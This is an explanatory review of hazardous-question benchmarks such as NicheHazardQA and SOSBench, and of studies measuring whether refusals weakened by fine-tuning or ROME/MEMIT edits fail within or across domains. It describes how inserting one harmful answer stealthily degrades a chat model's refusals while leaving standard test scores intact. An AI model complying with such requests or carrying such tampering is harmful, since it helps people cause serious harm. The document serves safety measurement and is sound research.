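# Benchmarks of hazardous questions in specialised domains, and whether unsafe behaviour spreads within and across domains

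## What it means for unsafe behaviour to spread between subjects, and how it is measured

Developers train chat models, the language models behind products such as ChatGPT, to refuse dangerous requests. This training works better on some subjects than others, so a model may refuse a dangerous question about explosives but answer an equally dangerous one about pharmacology. If somebody later alters the model, by further training or by editing its internal numerical values, its refusals may weaken only in the subject the alteration concerned or in others as well. Researchers study this with benchmarks of hazardous queries, which are questions whose full and correct answers would help someone do serious harm, and sort the questions by subject area, or domain. They measure how an intervention (any deliberate change to the model) in one domain affects the unsafe-response rate in another, which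 is the share of the model's answers to such questions that count as unsafe.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

After its initial training on a large body of text, a language model continues whatever a user types and has no consistent tendency to refuse. Developers add this tendency in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on requests paired with good answers, some of which are refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's version. Every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and both stages use a written specification of a safe answer for each category.

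So the rules differ by subject, and the line between answering and refusing is also harder to draw in some subjects than in others. OpenAI's earlier models learned to judge a request by its apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues show one of them, o3, fully answering a technical question and then refusing a blunter request for the same information. They consider this approach especially ill-suited to biology and cybersecurity, where legitimate users and attackers ask much the same questions. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* measures how helpful the answer is and *s* how well it follows the specification, each from 0 to 1. A plainly unsafe answer receives no reward, however helpful it is, while a refusal that offers a safe alternative can still receive a substantial one.

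Models may also learn shallower lessons from examples of refusal than their developers intended. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split such examples into a stock phrase of refusal and an explanation. The stock phrases made models rely on surface cues, so they could refuse a question about where to shoot a good photograph as if it were about how to shoot a person. A model that relies on alarming words will presumably do worse in domains where dangerous questions use neutral technical vocabulary. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a core of internal features that many kinds of refusal share, plus others specific to a style or domain. This suggests that damage to refusal in one domain could either spread to others or stay within it.

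### Three questions about domains

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how unsafe unmodified models are in each domain, using 200 harmful prompts in 14 categories put to 16 models. The pooled non-compliance rate was about 95% for violent crimes and 47% for specialised advice. Rates varied even more within single models. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranged from 17% on defamation to 92% on violent crimes, and GPT-4o from 20% on specialised advice to 100% in several categories. Some of this variation is probably intended, since an answer about someone's legal position does less harm than one about a weapon. Some of it arises because many categories held only about ten prompts, so one answer changes a model's rate by about ten points. The rates also exclude prompts that a provider's filter blocked before the model could reply, which can make a well-guarded category look poorly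 guarded.

A second question is whether damage to a model's safety in one domain spreads to others. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow domain starts to behave harmfully more broadly. Differences in a model's safety across domains before tampering do not show whether damage will spread. A model could start out much less safe on defamation than on violence, and tampering could still reduce its safety by the same amount in both.

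The reverse question is whether safety training in one domain makes a model safer in others. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a 7-billion-parameter model with no safety training, which gave unsafe answers to over 90% of harmful requests. They trained copies of it on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 safety examples. For some copies, all the safety examples came from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. Those copies became much safer in categories that their safety examples didn't cover. Even when protection spreads this way, damage may spread too, because the two could spread through different mechanisms.

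### Before and after

Most experiments on spread follow one design. The researcher picks a domain, uses some of its questions for the intervention and holds back the rest. The altered model answers the held-back questions, which test within-domain transfer, and questions from other domains, which test cross-domain transfer. The original model answers the same questions for comparison. A question can belong to two domains, so the researcher has to check for overlap. Del Pinal and colleagues searched 700 harassment prompts for chemical or biological content and removed the two that contained it.

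For a test set of *n* hazardous queries from one domain, four measures describe the result:

- Unsafe-response rate: *U* = (unsafe answers) / *n*
- Flip rate: *F* = (questions answered safely before and unsafely after) / *n*
- Net change: *Δ* = *U*(after) − *U*(before)
- Transfer ratio: *T* = *Δ*(untouched domain) / *Δ*(altered domain)

Answers can also move from unsafe to safe. If *R* is the share that do, then *Δ* = *F* − *R*, and the flip rate on its own says nothing about *R*. Take an invented test of 100 questions:

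| | Unsafe after | Safe after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe before | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Safe before | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

The flip rate is 14%, but the net change is only 2 points. If the intervention had no effect on safety, each of the 26 changed answers would be equally likely to go either way, and a split of 14 to 12 is about what 26 coin tosses would give. Looking only at the flip rate would therefore mean mistaking what is mostly fluctuation for damage. The gap between the flip rate and the net change can also be wide in published work. In one cross-topic test in *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* (2024), which introduced the NicheHazardQA benchmark, 17.0% of answers flipped to unethical, while the overall rate of unethical answers rose 6.8 points, from 15.9% to 22.7%.

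A model's answers can change between runs even with no intervention. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four unaltered models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each. The runs differed in temperature, which sets how much chance affects the choice of each word, and in the random seed, the number that starts the random process. Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label out of "refuse", "partial" and "comply". Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% did so across five seeds. These figures count any change in 20 (or five) tries, so they are higher than a single before-and-after comparison would show. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label 92.5% of the time, so two single runs would disagree on at most about 15 prompts in 100. A real study with 26 changed answers would therefore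 have some reason to suspect that the intervention had changed some of them, though not that it had made the model less safe on balance. Running the unaltered model a second time on the same questions would show how many answers change without the intervention.

The transfer ratio can also mislead. A value of 1 means that the untouched domain changed as much as the altered one, and 0 means that it did not change. In Del Pinal and colleagues' experiment, one copy trained on harassment examples went from 85.7% unsafe answers to 1.0% on harassment, and from 97.6% to 44.3% on chemical and biological requests, compared with 8.6% after training on a mixture of all categories. The ratio for the harassment-trained copy is 53.3 / 84.7, or about 0.63. A second copy, whose training examples followed a different set of ethical principles, ended at the same 44.3%, but its harassment rate fell only to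 17.1%. Its ratio is 0.78, which makes it look better at spreading protection only because it improved less on harassment. A high starting rate in the untouched domain also distorts the ratio. If damage takes the altered domain from 5% to 95% unsafe, a domain that started at 60% can rise by at most 40 points, so the ratio cannot exceed 0.44. Reports of the ratio should always include the four underlying rates.

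### Judge models and their errors

Larsen collected 70,000 answers, too many to read by hand, so a judge model, a language model with written instructions, labelled them safe or unsafe. This is now standard practice. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, combined five safety benchmarks in one public suite, and language models score the answers on four of them. The current release averages the scores of two judges on a five-point scale. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks, and found pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94 on the suite's easier refusal tests, against 0.67 on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The cut-off affects how consistent the labels are. In Larsen's data, 17.8% of prompts changed label between runs when partial answers counted as unsafe, compared with 11.4% when they counted as safe.

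A judge's mistakes can be mostly in one direction. For *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for models that take spoken input, human annotators labelled 500 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had marked 43 safe answers as unsafe and only 3 unsafe answers as safe. All 43 safe answers opened with a clear refusal and went on to harmless related material, such as advice on prevention. The judge marked 45.2% of the 500 answers as unsafe, compared with 37.2% for the annotators.

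A constant error of this sort would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, but the error may not be constant. An intervention that turns curt refusals into refusals with explanations could raise the measured unsafe-response rate without changing how safe the model is. Comparisons between domains have a similar weakness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four judges against 6,642 human labels and found that accuracy varied with the category of harm and the model under test. One judge correctly labelled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plainly worded requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. The test set was deliberately hard, containing only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. Li and colleagues' judge matched human labels on 95 of 100 answers from a more ordinary mixture, but this agreement may not hold for borderline answers, which an intervention is most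 likely to change.

Adding judges is of limited help, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. A better remedy is to have people check a sample from each domain and multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. In the *SARSteer* sample, the precision was 183 out of 226, or 81%, which lowers the reported rate from 45.2% to 36.6%, close to the human figure. Judges are also slightly inconsistent. Larsen found 154 prompts to which one model gave the same answer five times, word for word, and the judge gave mixed labels on 9 of them.

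### What a sound study controls for

Four controls distinguish the spread of unsafe behaviour from effects that look similar: a test of over-refusal, a check on general ability, a harmless intervention of the same size, and repeated runs.

Over-refusal means declining harmless questions that resemble hazardous ones. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that refused everything would score perfectly on any safety benchmark. This matters most for claims that protection has spread. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) used 1,000 harmless prompts that look toxic to compare two safety methods with similar scores on HarmBench. The untreated model refused 53% of the prompts, compared with 66% after one method and 99% after the other. Heavy refusal also does not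 guarantee safety. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of such harmless prompts and Baichuan2-7B refused only 5.6%, but their rates of harmful compliance were within each other's margin of error, at 11.7% and 13.5%.

Standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic are included to detect whether an intervention has damaged a model so badly that it writes nonsense. A judge may well label nonsense safe, because it helps nobody do harm. Larsen saw the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at the highest temperature, and suspected that the cause was incoherent answers rather than better refusals. These tests do not catch over-refusal, because their questions are not sensitive.

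The case for the other two controls rests largely on the study by Fraser and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on harmless instructions and answers from two collections, Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 pairs from each. Each run made five passes through the data, and they saved the model after each pass. They repeated every run with five random seeds. Together with further runs described below, this gave 150 versions to test on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 prompts, ten for each of 44 categories of risk.

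Harmless training made both models substantially less safe in every case. So a study that fine-tunes a model on dangerous chemistry answers and then finds more unsafe answers about propaganda has not yet shown that unsafe behaviour spread from chemistry. It needs to compare that model with a second one given the same amount of harmless training. Safety fell far less when the researchers trained Llama on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions. They conclude that most of the loss of safety comes from the newness of the material, which suggests that the comparison text should be about as unfamiliar to the model as the hazardous text.

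Repeated runs matter because the same training recipe gave different results. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly complied with 73% of the harmful requests under one seed and 82% under another, a difference of about 40 answers out of 440. Scores also varied when the same model was tested five times, generally more after fine-tuning than before. Chance could therefore easily produce a five-point rise in an untouched domain when the result comes from a single training run and a few dozen questions.

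These were small models, and the pattern did not hold everywhere. GPT-4o-mini became safer on average after Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's commercial service. They suspect that OpenAI applies its own safety measures during or after fine-tuning. If so, experiments on closed models measure the combined effect of the fine-tuning and the provider's safety measures, and outsiders cannot separate the two.

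## NicheHazardQA: one edit, tested within and across topics

In *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* (August 2024), Rima Hazra, Sayan Layek, Somnath Banerjee and Soujanya Poria tested how editing a single harmful answer into a chat model affects its refusals. They edited Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, with one question and answer from one domain, then compared it with the original model on other questions from that domain and on questions from other domains. They describe the work as the first on how model editing affects unethical answers.

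On NicheHazardQA, the study's own benchmark, the unsafe-response rate rose by about 30 points in the edited domain and about 2 points in the others. This is weaker evidence that the damage stays within one domain than it first appears, because the same experiment gave much smaller effects on other models, with another editing method and on another benchmark. The main result may also be due as much to repeated wording as to subject matter.

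### Building the benchmark

NicheHazardQA has about 500 questions. The researchers chose six sensitive domains, which they call topics: hate speech and discrimination (74 questions), fake news and propaganda (54), cruelty and violence (79), conspiracy theories and paranoia (47), control of the thoughts and emotions of learners (41), and advanced technology to create weapons (83). The remaining 120 or so questions mix several subjects and form a miscellaneous group, which the researchers left out of the experiment.

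The researchers prompted Mistral-7B-v0.1, which they treated as an unsafe model, to write harmful questions about each domain. They then put every question to another model with safety training. If that model answered a question, they discarded it as harmless, and they kept only the questions that drew an ethical objection. Mistral answered the remaining questions, and the researchers kept an answer only if ChatGPT-3.5 objected to it.

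This procedure selects questions that a safety-trained model recognises as bad. It drops dangerous questions worded in such neutral technical language that the filtering model answers them, although refusal training is probably most likely to fail on questions of that kind. The remaining questions tend to be openly objectionable. Several of the printed examples ask how to use some ordinary thing (poetry, psychology, existentialism) "to promote hate speech and discrimination". The existentialism question is objectionable, but a full answer seems unlikely to help anybody do serious harm. The accuracy of the answers is also uncertain, because ChatGPT-3.5 tested whether they were unethical and the researchers call them correct without further evidence. So a good part of NicheHazardQA measures how readily a model writes offensive or alarming text, and only some of it, mainly in the weapons domain,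 consists of hazardous queries in the strict sense.

Llama-2-7b-chat gave unsafe answers to about 28% of the questions before any edit. This is higher than expected, since other safety-trained models should refuse most of the questions that the filtering model refused. Perhaps Llama-2-7b-chat refuses less reliably than the filtering model, or the judge in the experiment was stricter than the filter.

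The researchers also used two older benchmarks. HarmfulQA, by Bhardwaj and Poria, has 1,960 harmful questions, of which they used 1,863. Its ten domains are academic fields, from history and culture to mathematics and logic, which indicate very little about the kind of harm a question involves. DangerousQA has 200 toxic questions (191 in the experiment), which Shaikh and colleagues generated with an OpenAI model from six adjectives such as "racist" and "illegal". It has no subject labels, so it allows a before-and-after comparison but no cross-domain test.

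### What one edit changes

A language model represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between words, and a feed-forward network then transforms each word's vector separately. Much research on model editing treats the feed-forward network as a memory, in which the vector for a subject acts as a key and the network's output for that key carries what the model associates with the subject. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that says Tim Cook runs Google. An edit should change the answer to Apple and leave everything else unchanged.

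ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, makes one such correction by changing a single matrix *W* in a single layer:

*W*(new) = *W* + *a b*ᵀ

Here *b* depends on the subject's key and *a* on the new answer. For any input vector *x*, the matrix's output shifts by *a* times the number *b* · *x*, which is large for the edited subject and for vectors that resemble it, and close to zero for most unrelated text. MEMIT, a related method, spreads its updates over several layers. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists the three properties that researchers traditionally check after an edit: whether the model gives the new answer, whether it still does when the question is reworded, and whether its answers to unrelated prompts stay the same. None of these checks tests whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

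*Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* used a whole harmful reply as the new answer, whereas an ordinary edit replaces only a word or two. A language model extracted a phrase from the question as the subject, such as "Nuclear Weapons", and the researchers tied the harmful reply to that phrase. The unedited model would usually refuse such a question, so the edit mostly replaces a refusal with an answer. It probably does more to teach the model to comply when the subject comes up than to add knowledge, although the researchers present their edits as accurate but sensitive information.

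### The test

For each domain, the researchers picked one question-answer pair at random and edited it into Llama-2-7b-chat. The original and edited models then answered the domain's remaining questions. For the cross-domain test, both models answered about 150 questions drawn in equal numbers from the other five domains. In HarmfulQA, the cross-domain sets had about 90 questions.

GPT-4 judged the answers and labelled one unsafe if it raised ethical concerns, which is a broader standard than whether it would help a wrongdoer. The researchers print one of the edited model's answers as an example of an unethical response. Asked about justifying colonialism, the model gave a muddled account of how the perpetrators of genocides blamed their victims. The researchers report no comparison of GPT-4's labels with human ones. They read some answers themselves and found that where both models gave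 an unsafe answer, the edited model's was often more extreme, but they don't say how many times this happened.

They also checked whether editing had broken the model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the original scored 46.86% and the edited versions they tested scored between 46.61% and 46.85%. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, barely changed. The rise in unsafe answers therefore doesn't come from general incoherence, and somebody who downloads an edited model would notice nothing on standard tests. In *Position*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give this stealth as one reason to treat editing as a serious safety risk, along with how few resources editing takes and how easily people can share altered models without verification.

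### Large changes inside the domain, small ones outside

The table gives the results for Llama-2-7b-chat on NicheHazardQA. The net changes and averages are recalculations from the published rates.

| Domain of the edit | Within: unsafe before → after | Within: flip rate | Within: net change | Across: unsafe before → after | Across: flip rate | Across: net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 24.6% → 53.4% | 31.5% | +28.8 | 35.4% → 38.1% | 15.6% | +2.7 |
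| Fake news | 30.1% → 66.0% | 41.5% | +35.9 | 30.4% → 34.5% | 16.2% | +4.1 |
| Cruelty | 30.7% → 52.5% | 21.7% | +21.8 | 33.3% → 35.4% | 11.6% | +2.1 |
| Conspiracy theories | 19.5% → 67.3% | 47.8% | +47.8 | 38.7% → 37.3% | 12.7% | −1.4 |
| Control of learners | 30.7% → 38.4% | 15.3% | +7.7 | 24.3% → 29.1% | 16.2% | +4.8 |
| Weapons | 35.3% → 74.3% | 40.2% | +39.0 | 26.4% → 28.5% | 12.5% | +2.1 |
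| Average | 28.5% → 58.7% | 33.0% | +30.2 | 31.4% → 33.8% | 14.1% | +2.4 |

The researchers summarise their experiments by the flip rate, which is not very misleading for the within-domain test because nearly all the changed answers went from safe to unsafe. The percentages correspond to about 123 of 371 answers becoming unsafe and 9 becoming safe.

Across domains, about 125 of 884 answers (14%) became unsafe, but 104 (11.8%) became safe, a net increase in unsafe answers of 2.4 percentage points. The net increase within the edited domain was 30.2 points, so the transfer ratio, which uses net changes, is 2.4 / 30.2, or about 0.08. The flip rates, 14% across domains and 33% within, are badly misleading because they ignore the answers that became safe. They suggest that the damage outside the edited domain was a little under half as large as the damage inside it.

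Altogether, 26% of the cross-domain answers changed label. Larsen's figures for an unaltered Llama 3.1 8B implied that at most about 15% of answers would change label between two single runs. The comparison is loose because the models and prompts differ, but it suggests that the edit affected answers in every domain and made the model clearly less safe only in the edit's own domain.

The test sets are small enough for chance to matter. If *b* answers out of *n* become unsafe and *c* become safe, the standard error of the net change is roughly

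√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

For hate speech, *b* is 23, *c* is 2 and *n* is 73, so the net change is 28.8 points, with a 95% margin of error of about ±12 points. The margins for the other five domains range from 9 to 16 points. The 7.7-point rise for control of learners could easily be due to which questions happened to be in the test, but the other five rises are too large for that.

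The averages have a margin of error of about 5 points within domains and 3.4 points across them. The true cross-domain change could therefore be anything from a 1-point fall to a 6-point rise. Even this range is too narrow, because the six cross-domain sets draw on the same 378 questions, and a typical question appears in more than two of them.

These margins are calculated as if the edits were fixed, and each domain had only one. If we treat the six edits as a sample of all those the researchers might have chosen, the margin on the within-domain average grows to about 15 points. The rise is still clearly real for this model, but its size is uncertain.

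The results on HarmfulQA were much weaker. Averaged over its ten fields, the unsafe-response rate rose from 21.7% to 24.8% within the edited field, a net change of about 3 points, and from 21.9% to 22.2% outside it, a change of about 0.4. The margins are roughly 2 and 3 points. The corresponding flip rates, 12.8% and 10.0%, again look much more alarming. Social sciences and education each rose by about 10 points, science and mathematics showed no net change, and health and business became slightly safer. On DangerousQA, nine answers became unsafe and one became safe, which raised the rate from 3.7% to 7.9%, an increase the researchers describe as almost double.

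### Other models and methods

The 30-point rise is the largest of seven results the researchers obtained on NicheHazardQA. They repeated the within-domain test with a larger Llama, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7b. On the original Llama, they also tried MEMIT and prompting the model to think step by step.

| Model and method | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Flip rate | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
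| Llama-2-7b, ROME | 28.5% | 58.7% | 33.0% | +30.2 |
| Llama-2-7b, ROME, step-by-step prompt | 19.9% | 33.8% | 27.1% | +13.9 |
| Gemma-7b, ROME | 16.2% | 24.2% | 18.9% | +8.0 |
| Llama-2-7b, MEMIT | 28.0% | 35.0% | 21.2% | +7.0 |
| Llama-2-13b, ROME | 9.1% | 15.8% | 13.2% | +6.7 |
| Mistral-7B, ROME | 30.0% | 32.8% | 13.5% | +2.8 |
| Llama-2-7b, MEMIT, step-by-step prompt | 19.9% | 19.7% | 13.2% | −0.2 |

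The flip rate can mislead, as in the last row, where the reported average shift from ethical to unethical answers is 13.18% but the unsafe-response rate did not rise at all. Mistral's average change is small, but its results in individual domains moved a lot in both directions. After an edit with a harmful answer about fake news, its unsafe-response rate in that domain fell from 47.2% to 23.5%, and it also became slightly safer on conspiracy theories. On hate speech, the rate rose from 11.0% to 39.4%. Gemma's rate rose from 4.2% to 36.2% on conspiracy theories and fell from 37.3% to 8.5% on weapons. A ROME edit seems to change the model's behaviour sharply, in a direction that depends on the model and the particular edit. If harmful edits only wore away refusals, falls this large would be hard to explain.

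The researchers also tried two, three and four edits in Llama-2-7b. They plotted only the flip rate, which rose steadily for cruelty but peaked at two edits for weapons and for control of learners. On DangerousQA it rose slightly but stayed near 5%. Adding harmful material therefore did not reliably produce more flips, which also suggests that the particular edit matters a good deal.

The published numbers contain some inconsistencies. In the MEMIT results for hate speech, the answers that stayed unsafe and those that became unsafe add up to 39.4%, but the reported total is 36.0%. More seriously, the unedited model's score differs between tables. On conspiracy theories, unedited Llama-2-7b gave unsafe answers to 19.5% of questions in the ROME comparison and 33.3% in the MEMIT comparison. The largest rise in the study, 47.8 points, is measured from the lower figure and would be 34 points if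 measured from the higher one.

### Domain or phrase

The researchers conclude that the effects of an edit are "typically more topic-centric and niche". In both Llama-2 models, all six edits raised the unsafe-response rate more in their own domain than outside it, a pattern that would rarely arise by chance. In Llama-2-13b, the average net change was +6.7 points within the edited domain and −0.5 across domains. The researchers report no cross-domain tests for Mistral or Gemma, so their conclusion applies only to Llama-2.

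The questions within each of the six domains may be linked more by wording than by subject matter. One of the paper's example edits concerns using poetry to promote hate speech, and its subject phrase is "Hate Speech and Discrimination", which is also the name of the domain. Other questions in the domain contain the same phrase. A ROME edit acts on the vector at the end of its subject phrase, so it will strongly affect any question that contains the phrase, whatever else the question is about. The phrase rarely appears outside the domain. An edit could therefore have a large effect within the domain and almost none across domains, even if the model had no general representation of hate speech as a subject.

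This explanation also accounts for the weak result on HarmfulQA, where questions in one academic field share few phrases. The researchers' explanation is that edits do more damage in sensitive areas such as hate speech and weapons than in areas such as history or health. Both explanations fit the averages, but the weapons result is some evidence against the one based on wording. If the edit there concerned nuclear weapons, as in another worked example, it raised the unsafe-response rate by 39 points on a set of questions that presumably covers many other weapons.

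Research on the mechanism of ROME adds some support for the wording account. *ThinkEval* (2025) scored editing methods on how well they preserve facts related to the edited one. On Llama-3-8B, ROME scored 0.685 and a newer method, AlphaEdit, scored 0.890. ROME is thus known to damage related facts even when the edit itself is harmless. According to *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), ROME and MEMIT divert the model's attention so that it no longer retrieves the old fact, rather than replacing the stored knowledge. Blocking a small set of weights brings the original knowledge back, even for edits not used to find those weights. If edits to refusals work in the same way, the edits in the NicheHazardQA experiment may have bypassed refusals for certain phrases while leaving the refusal mechanism intact.

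Researchers could distinguish between the two accounts by rewriting the test questions so that none contains the edited phrase, then measuring how much of the 30 points remains. They could also edit with a phrase that occurs in several domains. A later experiment of the same general design used refusal unlearning, which does not depend on a single subject phrase.

The cross-domain average could also hide differences between domains, because the researchers pooled all the cross-domain questions into a single published rate. Several domains overlap, such as fake news with conspiracy theories and hate speech with cruelty. An edit about conspiracy theories might have made answers about fake news less safe without affecting answers about weapons, and the published rate would not show this.

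HarmfulQA also fits the claim less well than its averages suggest. The two edits that raised the unsafe-response rate most within their own field also raised it most in other fields. The education edit raised it by 10.3 points within education and 9.5 points elsewhere, and the social sciences edit by 10.2 and 6.8 points. Across the ten fields, the correlation between within-field and cross-field change is about 0.76, as would happen if some edits were stronger than others. In NicheHazardQA, however, the correlation is −0.73 across six domains. Both correlations are unreliable with so few points, but the HarmfulQA results give no reason to expect damage to stay within an academic field.

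### Harmless edits as a comparison

*Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* has no harmless control. Every edit inserted a harmful answer, so the experiment cannot show how much of the damage came from the harmful content and how much from the editing itself. Fraser and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning alone made small models less safe. This does not always happen. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares harmless fine-tunes that weaken refusal with others that do not, in a collection of 138 models. A single edit changes far less of a model than fine-tuning does, but it might also make the model less safe even when the inserted answer is harmless.

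The same four researchers supplied a partial control a few months later. Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Arithmetic*, propose a way to restore safety to altered models, and to test it they made two kinds of edit to Llama-2-7b-chat with ROME. One used a harmful question and answer, as before. The other used an innocuous one, on a subject such as the long-term effects of bullying on its victims. These are the unsafe-response rates on NicheHazardQA before they applied their remedy:

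| Domain | Unedited | After a harmless edit | After a harmful edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 25.0% | 32.9% | 44.7% |
| Fake news | 27.3% | 43.6% | 54.5% |
| Cruelty | 28.6% | 28.6% | 35.7% |
| Conspiracy theories | 35.4% | 41.7% | 37.5% |
| Control of learners | 35.7% | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| Weapons | 37.3% | 41.0% | 51.8% |
| Average | 31.6% | 38.4% | 46.9% |

The harmful edit raised the average by 15.3 points, and the harmless edit raised it by 6.9, a little under half as much. On conspiracy theories, the harmless edit produced more unsafe answers than the harmful one, but only two more out of 48 questions. On AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions, the unsafe-response rate was 19.8% before editing, 25.2% after the harmless edit and 21.9% after the harmful one. So the harmful content seems to matter on NicheHazardQA, but a substantial part of the effect comes from editing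 itself.

This control probably exaggerates the effect of a typical harmless edit. The researchers assembled its questions and answers, about 40 innocuous pairs, as examples that can make a model less safe, so they are not a random sample of ordinary facts. Many also cover sensitive subjects, such as common propaganda tactics or forms of hate speech, and so share vocabulary with the benchmark. That makes them quite a good control for the wording account, since a harmless edit about hate speech should affect many of the same questions as a harmful one.

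The original study found an average within-domain rise of 30 points, but *Safety Arithmetic* found an average rise of 15 with the same model, method and benchmark. Its method section describes one edited model for each benchmark. If the researchers did this, most of the six domains had no edit of their own, and a 15-point average would mean far more cross-domain damage than the 2.4 points they found before. If they made a separate edit for each domain, the within-domain effect was half what it had been. Either way, the original figures look unstable, and the choice of edit is an obvious possible cause.

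Li and colleagues tested larger numbers of ordinary factual edits, using seven methods on 11 models. Most methods preserved general ability for fewer than 20 edits. Safety scores fell somewhat after a few dozen, even in models with safety training. But they measured safety with TruthfulQA and with ToxiGen, in which the model classifies statements as toxic or not, and neither tests whether a model refuses a dangerous request. The scores also may not mean much for a damaged model, because with many methods they were higher after 100 edits, when some methods had already damaged the models badly. In a family of models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, ROME edits degraded the larger ones more slowly, which matches the NicheHazardQA experiment, where Llama-2-13b was affected much less than Llama-2-7b.

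### How much one edit differs from another

A single random edit per domain may not be enough, because edits can differ in their effects. The best evidence for this comes from *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024). They inserted one stereotyped sentence into a model, for example one linking women with poor performance in mathematics, and measured bias on questions about gender, race, religion, sexual orientation and disability. They repeated each test with five different sentences. For ROME edits to Llama-3-8B, the standard deviation of the bias score across the five ranged from 1.6 to 14.9 points and averaged about 7.

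If edits to refusals vary as much, the result of any one edit could easily be 14 points from its domain's average. That would make the ranking of domains unreliable, though the average over six NicheHazardQA domains would still hold. Weapons and conspiracy theories had the highest unsafe-response rates after the edit, but a different random choice of edits might have put hate speech or fake news at the top.

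A single ROME edit can also make a model collapse at once. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced this to irregularities in the method's original implementation. With a corrected version they no longer saw collapse, even after many edits in a row. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) describes a similar correction. The researchers behind NicheHazardQA checked MMLU scores for the edited models with the most and the fewest unsafe answers, and the scores rule out collapse in those models. Milder side effects of the same flaw could still contribute to the erratic results for Mistral and Gemma.

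Chen and colleagues found a clear spread across domains, which the NicheHazardQA experiment did not. Editing one sentence about gender into Llama-3-8B raised its bias on most of the other types, including race and religion. The way they measured bias may explain part of this. The questions describe two people and give too little information to choose between them, so the unbiased answer is "unknown", and any definite answer counts as biased. Each edit replaced "unknown" with a definite answer for one subject. If the model learned from this to pick someone whenever it faced such a question, it would look more biased about race and religion without having become prejudiced about either. They tested how harmless edits affected general ability but did not report how those edits affected bias, which would have shown whether the content of the sentence mattered.

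Edits can apparently affect behaviour narrowly or broadly. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) used editing to change the ethical choices of AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. It reports that some edits changed an agent's behaviour in only one scenario, while others shifted its moral behaviour overall. The NicheHazardQA researchers and others have since used edited models mainly for testing: *SafeInfer* (2024) tests a defence on them, and *How (un)ethical are instruction-centric responses of LLMs?* (2024) tests them on a second benchmark, TechHazardQA.

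## SOSBench and later benchmarks of specialist knowledge

Most public sets of harmful questions use plain language, and NicheHazardQA's filter removed any question worded neutrally enough for a safety-trained model to answer. Chat models have learned to refuse requests that mention a bomb, but a chemist could ask for much the same thing by naming a compound. In *SoSBENCH*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,000 more technical requests like this in six sciences and tested 26 models on them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave unsafe answers to 50.3% of the new questions, although its unsafe-response rate on AdvBench can be as low as zero. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China, gave unsafe answers to 84.9%.

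Almost every model tested on SOSBench was least safe in pharmacology. Weaker safety training in that field probably explains some of the gap, but the benchmark's six sets of questions also differ in the kind and severity of harm. Three benchmarks from 2026, SciHazard, DualChem and RiskAtlas, each address a different weakness of SOSBench. However, SOSBench is still the main source for comparing safety across sciences, because SciHazard and RiskAtlas, the two newer benchmarks that cover several fields, do not report unsafe-response rates by domain.

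### Building the SOSBench questions

Jiang and colleagues took their starting terms from laws, standards and official classifications:

| Domain | Source of terms | Kind of term |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | NFPA 704, a US fire-safety standard | Substances with the top rating for flammability and instability |
| Biology | US quarantine rules; the World Health Organization's classification of diseases | Infectious and parasitic diseases |
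| Medicine | The same classification | Other physical illnesses, organs and body parts |
| Pharmacology | US lists of abused and controlled drugs | Addictive drugs and medicines |
| Physics | International rules on transporting radioactive material; US weapons and export law | Radioactive isotopes and weapons technologies |
| Psychology | Two standard classifications of mental disorders | Mental disorders |

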